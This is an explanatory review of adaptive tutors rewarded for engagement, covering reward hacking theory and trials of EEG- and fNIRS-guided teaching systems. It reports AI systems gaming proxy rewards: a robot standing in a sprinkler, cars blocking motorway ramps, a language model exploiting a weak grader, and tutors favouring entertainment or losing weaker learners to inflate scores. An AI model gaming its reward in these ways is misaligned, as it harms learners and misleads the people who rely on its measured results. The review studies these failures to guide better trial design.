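An action can change the sensor signal without changing the learner's mental state. Learners may frown at small print or shift the headband as they turn to a second screen, and the virtual reality headset may have raised ERUDITE's "learning" score in this way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a similar problem with a simulated robot whose job was to water tomatoes. The robot also received proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants appeared watered.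 Its true score was 5.86 under ordinary behaviour and 2.35 after training on the proxy.

Computer scientists call interference with the source of a reward *reward tampering*. A program can do this without intending to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a rare measurement error can become common simply because training keeps whatever scores highest.

Changing *arousal* affects the body and perhaps the mind. A countdown clock, loud music or a streak of prizes can raise a learner's heart rate and skin conductance, and the sensor will record this correctly. Whether it helps depends on the learner, since a clock may wake up a drowsy pupil but make an anxious one worse. Either pupil may also watch the clock instead of concentrating on the lesson.

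Of these routes, only changing the *lesson* alters what the learner practises. The tutor can switch to a better question or to the animated story. Tripathi and Kapralos warn that a tutor rewarded for completion or time on task may choose easier, more entertaining content. They also warn that a tutor rewarded for accuracy may set near-identical exercises that learners get right by matching patterns, or give so many hints that learners can't manage without them. These are arguments rather than experimental findings, but they fit what is known about practice scores.

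The tutor may also learn unhelpful ways to raise engagement before it learns helpful ones. A flashing animation might raise the engagement reading by 0.2 in every learner. A probing question might raise it by 0.2 in the half of the class who are ready for it and lower it by 0.1 in the rest, for an average rise of 0.05. If the readings are equally noisy, detecting the question's average effect, which is a quarter of the size, takes about 16 times as much data. A tutor with a few dozen learners could easily learn to use the animation without ever detecting the benefit of the question.

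### Why a tutor may avoid useful confusion

Learning something difficult often involves getting stuck. In experiments published in *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) and elsewhere, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues tested whether the resulting confusion is useful. As D'Mello and Graesser describe in *Confusion* (2014), learners discussed the flaws in sample research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some discussions the characters disagreed, with one or both of them wrong, and asked the learner to decide who was right. The characters corrected all the misleading information before the end.

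Learners who weren't confused by the disagreements gained about as much as from discussions without any, but those who were confused gained substantially more, including on tests that asked them to find flaws in very different studies. Learners were reluctant to admit confusion, and the researchers detected it better from learners' answers to questions right after each disagreement. A tutor that relied on ratings would have missed much of it.

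The researchers controlled the disagreements but not who became confused. Some of the benefit might have come from closer attention, which helped learners notice the contradiction. In another experiment, the group told some learners that their correct answers were wrong. Those who reported confusion learned more than people who got accurate feedback, and the misled learners spent longer studying the explanation that followed. D'Mello and Graesser think this extra effort helps learning, rather than the confusion itself. They also caution that most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

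Confusion does little good until it is resolved. Among people trying to work out why a device such as a doorbell had failed, those who partly resolved their confusion did better on a later test than those who stayed confused. According to D'Mello and Graesser, long confusion tends to turn into frustration, then boredom and giving up. There may be a useful range between too little confusion and too much, but they had not yet measured its limits. The effect also depends on the source of the confusion. *Not all confusion is productive* (2019), a randomised trial, compared three ways of inducing confusion in science lessons and found the largest gains from scenarios in which something breaks down. Feedback matters too, since people who make a mistake on a test and get no correction rarely give the right answer the next time (Metcalfe, 2024).

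An engagement reward can penalise confusion that helps people learn. Suppose a contradiction holds the engagement reading at 0.3 for three slots, and the reading rises to 0.8 in the fourth when the learner works it out. The total is 1.7, while a smooth explanation with a steady reading of 0.5 earns 2.0, so the tutor will drop the contradiction even if every learner resolves it. A reward for positive expressions has the same problem, because confused people tend to furrow their brows. Under the formula for the preschool robot, a fall in valence from 20 to −40 would immediately reduce the reward by 12 points, whatever the child learned afterwards.

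Some sensors have the opposite flaw and register struggle as high engagement. A tutor rewarded for high readings from such a sensor would earn the most reward by keeping the learner stuck. Rewarding confusion directly would create the same incentive, since the reward would stop as soon as the learner understood.

### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can go wrong in this way. Let J₁(π) be the total proxy reward that policy π earns on average, and J₂(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the tutor could adopt two policies, π and π′, such that

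J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, changing from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the designer wants. In the toy lesson, replacing six slots of retrieval practice with six stories raises total engagement from 3.0 to 5.1 and lowers learning from 18 to 3, so the pair is hackable.

The definition turns out to be very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a tutor can choose its actions with any probabilities it likes, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same value. (Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the ranking unchanged.) Even a proxy that puts the individual activities in the right order can fail. Imagine a quick quiz on which learners score 0.9 after retrieval practice, 0.8 after a worked example and 0.1 after a story:

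| Policy | Quiz score per slot | Later test points per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval practice 80% of the time, story 20% | 0.74 | 2.5 |
| Always a worked example | 0.80 | 2.0 |

Switching from the mixture to worked examples raises the quiz score but reduces learning, so the two rewards are hackable. However, a tutor that fully maximised the quiz score would always choose retrieval practice, which is also best for learning. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same criticism, that we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

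Limiting the tutor's choices makes a rough proxy safer. If the tutor had to use a single activity for the whole lesson, it would have only three policies, and the quiz would rank them correctly. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Finding such a proxy requires knowing a good deal about the true reward.

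Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what a school would care about. They start from a *base policy*, such as the way teachers already run the lesson, and require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars were trained to help traffic flow, with average speed as the proxy. The cars blocked the motorway entrances, which let traffic already on the motorway move freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The measured penalty for commuting time was about 25 times that of the base policy.

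They also proved a limit on how much harm a correlated proxy can do:

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both changes are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. Each situation's new share of the time is squared and divided by its old share, and χ² is the sum of the results minus 1.

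In the toy example, the validation study can serve as the base policy, with r = 0.76 and the two activities used equally. If the tutor shifts to 60% worked examples, χ² is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 − 1 = 0.04. Average engagement rises by 0.05 standard deviations, but the term subtracted from it is 0.13, so the formula allows a learning loss of up to 0.11 standard deviations. The actual loss is 0.09. The formula sets no limit on the possible loss from animated stories, because the base policy never used them.

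### What happens as training goes on

The selection example assumed normal distributions, in which extreme errors are very rare. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens as a designer accepts only options with ever higher values of a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. With normal distributions, the correlation between proxy and goal fades among the remaining options, but the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which would not be true of a proxy that has independent errors and a correlation of 0.3 with the goal. But if the proxy and goal are jointly normal, the goal keeps rising with any positive correlation.

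El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that over-optimising can become useless or even harmful when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge ones turn up fairly often. Suppose that one lesson design in 1,000 makes the headband slip and produces an enormous reading. A designer who tries ten designs has a 1% chance of including one like this. With 5,000 designs the chance is over 99%, and the designer will almost certainly pick one. If slipping is unrelated to teaching quality, the chosen lesson will be average and the search will have achieved nothing. If bad lessons make people fidget and so cause more slipping, the chosen lesson will probably be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case of this second kind, with the largest errors tending to occur where the goal is low, and found that the goal fell towards its minimum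 as the proxy increased.

These results concern extreme selection, which a tutor with few learners and few actions may never reach. Good early results are therefore weak evidence about later ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a high proxy reward typically goes with real quality early in training, until the program reaches unfamiliar territory where superficial features dominate the score. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. In the study they discuss most closely, the researchers built flawed proxies for nine settings, but hacking occurred in only five.

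A flawed reward can also do damage when the right policy still earns the most. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses methods that adjust action probabilities gradually. If a poor action starts out common and earns more than the current average, training can stall around it for some time, even though a better action would earn more. A tutor that started out telling many stories might keep telling them for this reason. It would eventually move on with unlimited data, but a school may not have enough learners for that.

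The most detailed recent measurements come from language models. The tutor that Dutch high-school students use trains on grades from a language model, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects similar grades. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions while a second model graded each answer against a checklist. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grading. With a weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At each stage of medical training, the researchers looked at the checklist items for which the model had just begun to get credit. With the weak grader, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

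Even after the model was trained with a better grader, judges who compared answers without a checklist preferred those from the original, untrained version. The training had mostly made answers more complete, while correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. This evidence is limited because the judges were also language models and the task was answering questions, not teaching. But a checklist of good teaching has the same weakness, because a tutor can learn to meet more of the listed criteria in each conversation while unlisted qualities get worse. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Wang and Huang's general proof that a program optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures omit.

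### The case for rewarding engagement

The best argument for rewarding engagement is that pupils learn nothing from retrieval practice if they aren't paying attention, and nothing from the rest of a lesson if they have closed the app. If engagement is a cause of learning, a tutor that raises it is useful, and a designer who ignores it may build a tutor that is excellent in theory but that nobody uses.

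As with the vocabulary tutor, quitting can change which activity is best. In the toy lesson, if 70% of the remaining learners stay after each slot of retrieval practice, six slots yield an average of 8.8 points per learner. If 95% stay after each worked example, six worked examples yield an average of 10.6. Stories still yield the least, at most 3 points.

Raising attention within an activity can also increase learning. In the toy validation study, half the learners were attentive and gained two more points than the others. If the tutor removes a distraction from the screen and the attentive share rises to 60%, with the activities unchanged, the average engagement reading rises by 0.19 standard deviations. This moves the policy as far from the base policy as the shift to worked examples did, so the term to subtract is again 0.13. The formula guarantees that learning rises by at least 0.08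 standard deviations, and it actually rises by 0.18. The reply is strongest in cases like this, where the change is modest, the activities are familiar and the engagement reading rises because people are attending to the material.

The guarantee assumes that learners whom the tutor has made attentive learn as much as those who were already attentive. This is plausible if the tutor removed a distraction, but not if it raised everyone's pulse with a countdown clock. The guarantee also stops holding once nearly everyone is attentive, because the tutor can then raise the engagement reading further only by affecting the sensor signal, increasing arousal or changing the lesson. If it is still rewarded for a higher reading, it will start to do these things. A reward that stops growing once attention is adequate fits the reply much better than one that grows without limit.

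The場 case for rewarding engagement also depends on the setting and on what else the tutor is rewarded for. Pupils in a classroom can't leave, so the only reason to reward engagement there is to hold their attention. If a tutor plans ahead and is already rewarded for later learning, an extra reward for engagement counts the same benefit twice. A bandit can't plan ahead, but a small reward for recovering a lost learner's attention could make up for that.

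Even a genuine measure of learning can reward the tutor for driving learners away if it averages only those who take the final test. Suppose five learners would gain 4 points each and five would gain 1, for an average of 2.5. If the five weaker learners quit before the test, the average rises to 4 and the tutor earns more reward. Counting each learner who quits as a gain of zero lowers the average to 2 instead. Ruan and colleagues went further with their maths tutor and deducted 8 points for every child who quit. Either rule rewards the tutor for keeping learners involved, without needing an engagement sensor.

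## What trials of these systems have found

Several teams have tested closed-loop tutors on real learners against another way of teaching. Hardly any of these tutors used reinforcement learning. In most, the designers wrote either a fixed rule, such as vibrating a scarf when engagement stays low, or instructions for a language model. The trials therefore test whether acting on the signal helps people learn. They provide little evidence about heavy optimisation, because a fixed rule can't discover new ways to raise a reading. ERUDITE did train a policy, but it had no control group, so its 26% improvement may not be due to the policy.

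### Calling back lost attention

The simplest closed-loop system detects a fall in engagement and tries to regain attention without changing the lesson. In *Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement*, Szafir and Mutlu (2012) had a humanlike robot tell 30 people a ten-minute Japanese folk tale. Each listener wore a cheap headset that measured the EEG engagement index from the forehead. With ten listeners, the robot raised its voice and gestured whenever the index dropped. It gave these cues at random times to another ten and gave none to the last ten. Soon afterwards, the robot asked 14 questions about the story.

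Listeners whose cues followed the EEG answered 9.00 questions correctly on average, compared with 7.44 for those with random cues and 6.30 for those without cues. The paper's headline figure, a 43% improvement, compares 9.00 with 6.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of using the EEG to time the cues from the effect of the cues themselves, since a louder, livelier robot might help people remember a story whenever it speaks up. The difference between EEG-timed and random cues, which isolates the EEG's contribution, was not significant (p = 0.118). The data are consistent with EEG-timed cues producing anything from half a question fewer to three and a half questions more answered correctly than random cues.

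The cues' effect on the signal is also less clear than it looks. Without cues, engagement was lower in the 30 seconds after a detected drop than in the 30 seconds before it. With cues, it didn't change significantly, and Szafir and Mutlu conclude that the robot's behaviour halted the decline. That doesn't follow for the random cues, because they weren't triggered by a decline.

*AttentivU* (Kosmyna and Maes, 2019) tested a vibrating scarf. In the main study, 36 people watched three video lectures, on neural networks, Bitcoin and DNA cloning. The scarf vibrated during one lecture when the engagement index had been low for at least 15 seconds, vibrated at random during another, and stayed still during the third. The pairing of lectures with conditions varied across participants.

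| When the scarf vibrated | Average engagement (0 to 100) | Quiz score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| When engagement was low | 51.7 | 7.35 |
| At random | 35.3 | 5.27 |
| Never | 28.1 | 4.38 |

These are large differences, and here the well-timed cues beat the random ones by more than two points. The differences in engagement were statistically significant, but the paper reports no significance test for the quiz, and the published figures make it hard to calculate one. With 36 people, the standard deviation of 3.16 in the first row should give a standard error of 0.53, but the paper gives 1.08.

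The random condition was also a weaker control than it appears. Random vibrations came every four to six minutes, so a lecture might contain two to four of them, while vibrations triggered by low engagement could recur within a minute if engagement stayed low. The two conditions may therefore have differed in the number of reminders as well as their timing. Participants also knew what a vibration was supposed to mean. One deliberately stopped paying attention to test the scarf, and noticed that it reacted in the first lecture but not in the last. People who think a device has stopped working may try less hard. In the lectures without vibrations, participants rated their engagement at 1.02 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, so almost all of them chose the lowest rating. It seems more likely that they were judging the scarf than that none of them had been engaged at all.

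A second study tested the scarf in a lecture hall with 12 students over three weekly lectures on virtual reality. Students whose scarves vibrated in response to their EEG averaged 6.87 on the quizzes, against 3.67 with random vibrations and 2.68 with none. Each group had only four people, and Kosmyna and Maes treat the result as preliminary. They also describe all their quiz results as "momentary" learning, because each quiz came straight after the lecture.

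The third system of this type trained a perceptual skill. In *Enhancing learning in a perceptual-cognitive training paradigm using EEG-neurofeedback*, Parsons and Faubert (2021) asked people to track four balls among eight identical ones moving around a virtual cube. The system monitored peak alpha frequency, the frequency within the EEG's alpha band at which power is highest. This tends to be higher when people perform well. If it fell below 95% of the person's baseline, the four target balls turned faintly red for up to half a second as a reminder. Correct answers made the balls move faster on the next attempt, whether or not the training used EEG.

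Forty people took part, in four groups of ten. One group trained with the reminders, one had sham feedback (the equivalent of a placebo), one trained in the ordinary way and one did not train. After ten sessions over five weeks, the group with real reminders had improved faster and further than those with sham feedback or ordinary training. The advantage remained once the reminders stopped, which matters most because the red tint revealed part of the answer and would have raised anybody's score while it was on. This is one of the better-controlled results in the field, although the researchers tested the skill in the same form in which people had practised it.

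### Changing the difficulty or the pace

Other systems use the signal to set the lesson's difficulty or pace. The alternative is harder to improve on here, because a tutor can also adjust difficulty from right and wrong answers, which take no extra effort to collect.

Walter and colleagues made this comparison with their tutor for addition in base eight. For 13 people, the difficulty level followed predicted workload. Another 11 used an error-based tutor, which raised the difficulty by one level after five right answers in a row and lowered it by one after three wrong answers in a row. Everyone worked through 180 problems in about 45 minutes and took an 11-problem test before and after.

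The EEG group gained 3.54 problems on average and the error group 3.45. Based on the individual scores, the uncertainty in this difference is a little over two problems in either direction, so the trial could have missed a useful advantage for either tutor. Still, the expensive EEG cap and workload model produced no visible benefit over a simple error-based rule.

Across the 13 learners, the share of practice problems solved had almost no correlation with the gain in test score (−0.07). One learner got 88.9% of the practice problems right but solved none of the test problems before or after the lesson. The tutor never took this learner beyond a difficulty of 3.2, while most of the group reached 6.6. The learner mentioned earlier who got only 10% of the practice problems right went from zero to eight on the test, the joint largest gain in the trial. The tutor displayed the correct answer after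 every attempt, so people could learn from problems they had failed.

One participant with test anxiety reported feeling very comfortable with the EEG tutor because it lowered the difficulty whenever the work was close to overwhelming. That comfort has some value for an anxious learner, but a tutor that prevents strain can also keep learners from practising problems that require it.

Beauchemin and colleagues adjusted the pace instead. Their 55 participants learned to name 32 star constellations from pictures, in four blocks of multiple-choice questions. At the fixed pace, each question stayed on the screen for five seconds and the answer for another five. In the second and third blocks of the adaptive version, these times could vary between three and eight seconds. The program estimated mental load from alpha power at one electrode towards the back of the head, and gave learners more time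 when the estimate was high and less when it was low. A third group had the adaptive pace and an incentive. The researchers told them that better scores would earn more entries in a draw for a $200 gift card, though everyone eventually received the same number.

From the first block to the last, scores rose by 51.0 percentage points at the fixed pace and 48.8 points at the adaptive pace. The difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with the adaptive pace being up to about four points better or eight points worse. People with the adaptive pace felt less rushed, but they enjoyed the task less (3.64 against 4.71 on a seven-point scale) and were less satisfied with it. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that racing a clock may have made the fixed version more exciting.

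The group with the adaptive pace and the incentive gained significantly more than the group with the adaptive pace alone, and Beauchemin and colleagues present motivation as a catalyst for the brain-computer interface. The design can't support that interpretation because no group had the incentive at the fixed pace. As they acknowledge, the prize might have raised scores just as much without any EEG.

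The program may also have adapted in the wrong direction. In the team's pilot data, alpha power fell as mental load rose, as it usually does. Yet the paper uses alpha power itself as the load score and classes readings above the upper threshold as high load. If the software followed that description, it gave extra time to the learners who needed it least. The error may be only in the write-up. But the program changed the pace after about half of the questions, so adapting in the wrong direction would have mattered a good deal.

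### Combining the signal with performance

Some systems use the learner's answers as well as the signal. One, published in 2019, taught 14 people reverse Polish notation, a way of writing arithmetic with the operator after the numbers (3 4 + for 3 + 4). After each part of the lesson, it chose whether the next activity should be a problem to solve or a worked example to read, based on the learner's engagement, workload and progress. It made 16 such choices during the lesson. Each learner first completed 144 memory and arithmetic exercises to train a personal workload model. The researchers reported better learning outcomes and a better experience when the choices took account of the learner's mental state. With 14 people, the result is encouraging at most, and the long calibration would be hard to fit into a school day.

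The clearest favourable result comes from *Combining Neural and Behavioral Measures Enhances Adaptive Training* (Rahman, Files and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to press a button when every figure on the screen carried a rifle and hold back if any did not. Difficulty depended on the number of figures, from one to five. One group always saw a single figure. For a second group, a high score in one block of trials made the next block harder and a low score made it easier. For a third group, the changes also depended on EEG readings. The program raised the difficulty only if the score was high and the ratio of theta to alpha power had risen by more than 5%, and lowered it only if the score was low and the ratio had fallen by more than 5%.

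The test was a simulated ten-minute drive through a desert village, with both familiar and new kinds of threat to identify. It is a better measure than the practice score because all the groups took the same test.

| Training | People analysed | Correct responses on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Score and EEG combined | 12 | 61.6% |
| Score alone | 10 | 52.6% |
| Always the easiest level | 22 | 55.9% |

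The combined version did significantly better than both alternatives. But the analysis leaves out 12 of the 22 people who trained with the score alone, six because of technical failures and six because they responded to too few items on the drive. It leaves out seven of the 19 in the combined group, four for technical failures and three for too few responses. Excluding people because of how they behaved on the final test can distort a comparison, since the training may have affected that behaviour. The data for the easiest level came from an earlier experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to that training.

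The reason the combination worked is also uncertain. In half of all blocks, the EEG cancelled a change that the score alone would have triggered, so difficulty was much steadier in that group. Rahman and colleagues found no convincing evidence that steadiness explained the benefit, but steadiness and group membership were so closely correlated that a trial with ten or twelve people per group could hardly separate their effects. Adding a group in which the program cancelled the same share of changes at random would show whether the brain signal mattered.

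Mark, Kraft and colleagues (2022) carried out the longest of the difficulty trials, in *Neuroadaptive Training via fNIRS in Flight Simulators*. fNIRS, or functional near-infrared spectroscopy, shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen-rich blood is in the brain tissue beneath. Twelve people with no flying experience practised three tasks over four sessions in two weeks: landing a plane, flying through rings, and recalling instrument readings after a distraction. In both groups, performance in one session set the difficulty level for the next. In one group, the program then moved people up a level if the blood-oxygen signal indicated that their workload was falling, and down a level if it was rising.

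The brain-signal group reached higher levels than the control group in landing and in recalling instruments, but not in the ring task. The level reached is a poor measure of learning here because the extra rule set it directly. Two people who flew equally well could move up by different amounts if their brain signals differed. Performance is a better measure, and those results were mixed. At a given level, the brain-signal group landed more smoothly. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of instrument questions they answered correctly. In the ring task, the control group advanced further but then flew through fewer rings in the last session, while the brain-signal group improved. Mark and colleagues count both the faster progress in two tasks and the slower progress in the third as successes, the latter because it kept people from advancing beyond their skill. Both readings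 may be right, but researchers need to specify before a trial which result would count as failure.

The two systems also use their signals in opposite ways. A rising ratio of theta to alpha often means a rising workload. Rahman and colleagues treated it as a sign of focus and made the task harder only if it was present. Mark and colleagues treated rising workload as a reason to make the task easier. Both rules could be correct, since the tasks and sensors differed. But neither trial tested the reverse rule, so the favourable results are weak evidence of what the signals mean.

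### Changing the explanation

NeuroChat gives the engagement score to a language model, which can rewrite the lesson itself. Baradari and colleagues had each participant spend 20 minutes learning about *Tyrannosaurus rex* and 20 minutes learning about the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. Participants used NeuroChat for one topic and an ordinary chatbot told to act as a tutor for the other. They did not know that one version was reading their brain activity. After each session, they took a quiz and wrote a 15-minute essay.

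The average engagement reading was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher with NeuroChat, but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the analysis. A simple comparison gave p = 0.063, while one that also allowed for the order of the two sessions gave p = 0.029. The researchers had a reason to allow for order, since many people changed their approach in the second session, once they knew that a quiz was coming. But they chose this analysis after the interviews, and a result that falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only after such a change is fragile.

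The trial found no clear difference in learning. Quiz scores averaged 61.02% with NeuroChat and 60.66% without it. Essays averaged 18.27 out of 25 with NeuroChat and 17.69 without it, marked by an English teacher who didn't know which chatbot each writer had used.

The quiz may even have favoured NeuroChat, because the researchers counted only questions on material that had come up in the person's conversation, so a chatbot that covered less ground would not lose marks. Some participants described NeuroChat's replies as less dense. Of the 24 participants, 14 found it more lifelike, creative or engaging, and several said it encouraged curiosity. Eight preferred the ordinary chatbot's textbook style, and two found facts harder to memorise from NeuroChat. One participant compared the two chatbots to "learning for personal interest and studying for an exam".

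The higher engagement readings may have come entirely from NeuroChat's conversational style rather than from its adapting to the brain signal. Its instructions called for analogies, examples and questions to the learner, which could hold people's attention whatever score the chatbot received. A control equivalent to Szafir and Mutlu's random cues would give a chatbot the same instructions but someone else's engagement scores.

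In early versions, before the trial, the researchers instructed the language model to optimise for engagement, and its replies often became overly casual and upbeat. They noticed this only because they read the replies, and they got better teaching when they described the score as a proxy for cognitive load. This wasn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because no training took place, but it shows how readily a capable model can produce entertainment when instructed to optimise for engagement.

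### The main trials compared

| Trial | Signal and response | Comparison | People | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szafir and Mutlu | Engagement index; robot speaks louder and gestures | Random cues; no cues | 30 | Recall 9.00, 7.44 and 6.30 out of 14; significant only against no cues |
| Kosmyna and Maes, main study | Engagement index; scarf vibrates | Random vibrations; none | 36 | Engagement 51.7, 35.3 and 28.1; quiz 7.35, 5.27 and 4.38 out of 10, with no test of significance |
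| Parsons and Faubert | Peak alpha frequency; target balls turn faintly red | Sham feedback; ordinary training; no training | 40 | Faster and greater improvement, which lasted without the reminders |
| Walter and colleagues | Predicted workload; difficulty changes | Difficulty follows errors | 24 | Gains of 3.54 and 3.45 out of 11 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Alpha power; pace changes | Fixed pace; adaptive pace with incentive | 55 | No gain over fixed pace, and less enjoyment; more learning with the incentive |
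| Rahman and colleagues | Theta/alpha ratio and score; difficulty changes | Score alone; easiest level | 44 | 61.6%, 52.6% and 55.9% correct on a new task; both differences significant |
| Mark and colleagues | Blood oxygen and performance; difficulty changes between sessions | Performance alone | 12 | Higher levels in two tasks out of three; mixed results for performance |
| Baradari and colleagues | Engagement index; chatbot changes its explanations | Ordinary chatbot tutor | 24 | Higher engagement; quiz 61.02% and 60.66% |

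Six of these eight trials tested people only during the session in which they learned. The other two tracked practice over several weeks. None shows how an adaptive lesson on school or university material affects memory a week later.

### Why some trials found gains and others didn't

The results depend partly on what each system was compared with. Adapting to brain signals brought no detectable gain in learning when the alternative was an error-based tutor, a steady pace or a competent chatbot. The robot's clearest advantage was over a robot that didn't try to recover attention. The main exception is Rahman and colleagues' system, which beat another adaptive system. However, that other system did slightly worse than training that never got harder, so it may have been a weak comparison.

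Lapses of attention also do more harm in some lessons than in others. Someone who drifts off for 30 seconds of a story or lecture misses that material and can't go back, so a reminder at that moment could save some of it. Someone reading a chatbot's reply can reread the paragraph and lose only a few seconds. This would explain why the robot and the scarf seemed to help while NeuroChat did not, even though all three used versions of the same index. It would also mean that a sensor is most useful in lessons that proceed at a fixed speed, and least useful in the self-paced software that most tutoring systems provide.

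The type of response may also matter. The robot, the scarf and the red tint all directed people back to the material they were supposed to be learning. Changing the pace, difficulty or explanation alters the lesson, so misreading the learner's state can make the lesson worse. A mistaken vibration from the scarf only briefly distracts the learner, but a misreading by Walter and colleagues' tutor could leave someone on easy sums for most of the session.

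Several of the favourable results came from systems that checked performance alongside the signal. The two systems that adjusted difficulty without a clear benefit relied on EEG alone and didn't check whether the learner's answers were right. A tutor that doesn't check answers can mistake a learner who has given up for one who needs a harder problem.

Another possible explanation is chance. In a trial with ten people per group, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the true effect. Researchers are also more likely to publish a trial if the system worked. Because there are so few trials and they differ in so many ways, any pattern found afterwards is only a hypothesis. Researchers could test this one fairly cheaply, for instance by using the same vibrating scarf with one lecture that learners can pause and replay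 and another that they can't.

### Ratings and practice scores

The memory experiments described earlier gave reasons to distrust learners' ratings and practice scores, the measures a designer without sensors would probably use. Larger trials have since found the same problems in real courses.

In a study published in 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. Some students listened to a polished lecture by an experienced teacher. Others worked on the same material in small groups, attempting problems before the teacher explained the solutions. The students swapped methods for a second topic. At the end of each class, they rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a test. Those who had worked on problems scored about half a standard deviation higher but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

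The researchers attributed this to the effort involved. Students mistake the ease of following a smooth explanation for understanding, while struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn. The test came at the end of the class, so this trial can't show how long the advantage lasted, but it does show that students were already misjudging how much they had learned that day.

Practice scores were a misleading measure of learning in a different way in a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version of it, or with only their books and notes. Both chatbots used GPT-4. The tutoring version had instructions to give hints without revealing answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary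 chatbot than with only books and notes, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. On a later exam taken without any help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

Many students had evidently used the ordinary chatbot to get answers. A program rewarded for practice scores would have chosen either chatbot over none, although the ordinary one harmed learning and the other made no measurable difference. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their own judgement was a poor guide to the harm.

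Baradari and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2024 vocabulary trial by Leong and colleagues. Material personalised by a language model made learners more motivated and gave them a stronger sense of competence, but it produced no measurable short-term gain in learning.

Newer models have produced better results under close supervision. In a 2025 trial in British secondary schools, Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Human tutors checked each message before the pupil saw it. Pupils corrected their immediate mistake about as often with LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. But pupils helped by LearnLM solved the first problem of the next topic about 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those taught by a human tutor alone. A reward based only on immediate corrections would have scored the two kinds of tutoring about equally and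 missed this later difference.

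## Testing whether the tutor teaches

A trial can show a difference in learning only if its designers planned to measure learning. The team therefore needs to choose the outcome measure before it trains the tutor, so that the results can't bias the choice.

### Choosing the outcome and the comparisons

For most school subjects, a good main outcome is a test that learners take without help a week or more after the last lesson. A second test should measure transfer, the use of the same knowledge in an unfamiliar kind of problem. After lessons on adding fractions, learners might calculate 2/7 + 3/5 in the delayed test and work out whether the contents of two part-filled jugs will fit into a third in the transfer test. The team should name one of these tests as the main outcome in advance. If the team measures five unrelated outcomes and the tutor affects none of them, there is a 23% chance that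 at least one will show a difference with p below 0.05.

Scores on the two tests must not count toward the tutor's reward, and the test questions must stay out of its question bank. Otherwise the tutor could raise scores by drilling those questions, and the trial would have no independent measure of learning.

The analysis also has to allow for what learners knew at the start. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists the usual practices in classroom trials. Researchers check that the groups had similar pre-test scores, leave out students who scored near the top, and set final problems that match the structure of the earlier ones. They often report the normalised learning gain, which in its common form is

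(final score − pre-test score) / (maximum score − pre-test score)

A pupil who rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 and one who rises from 90 to 95 both have a normalised gain of 0.5, because each made half of the improvement possible. But a fall from 95 to 90 counts as −1, so a few strong pupils can swing the average. Comparing final scores after a statistical adjustment for pre-test scores is safer. Any decision to exclude pupils should depend on the pre-test alone, because the tutor can influence everything that comes later.

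*HOPE* (2023), a method for evaluating policies from past records, uses data from a classroom study with a typical design. Over seven semesters, 1,307 students read a textbook, took a pre-test, worked with the tutor and took a post-test. They got no feedback on their test answers and could not return to earlier questions, which limits how much they could learn from the pre-test. The design has no delayed test, but a team could add one without changing anything else.

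The next choice is what to compare the tutor with. Four groups can separate the value of the signal from everything else that comes with it:

| Group | What guides the teaching | What its difference from the first group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full tutor | Answers and signal | |
| Answers only | Answers, with a policy trained in the same way | The value of the sensor |
| Replay | Adaptations recorded from another learner | The value of fitting the adaptations to this learner |
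| No adaptation | A good fixed lesson | The value of the whole adaptive system |

Everyone should wear the sensor, even if their tutor ignores it, so that any discomfort or self-consciousness affects all the groups alike.

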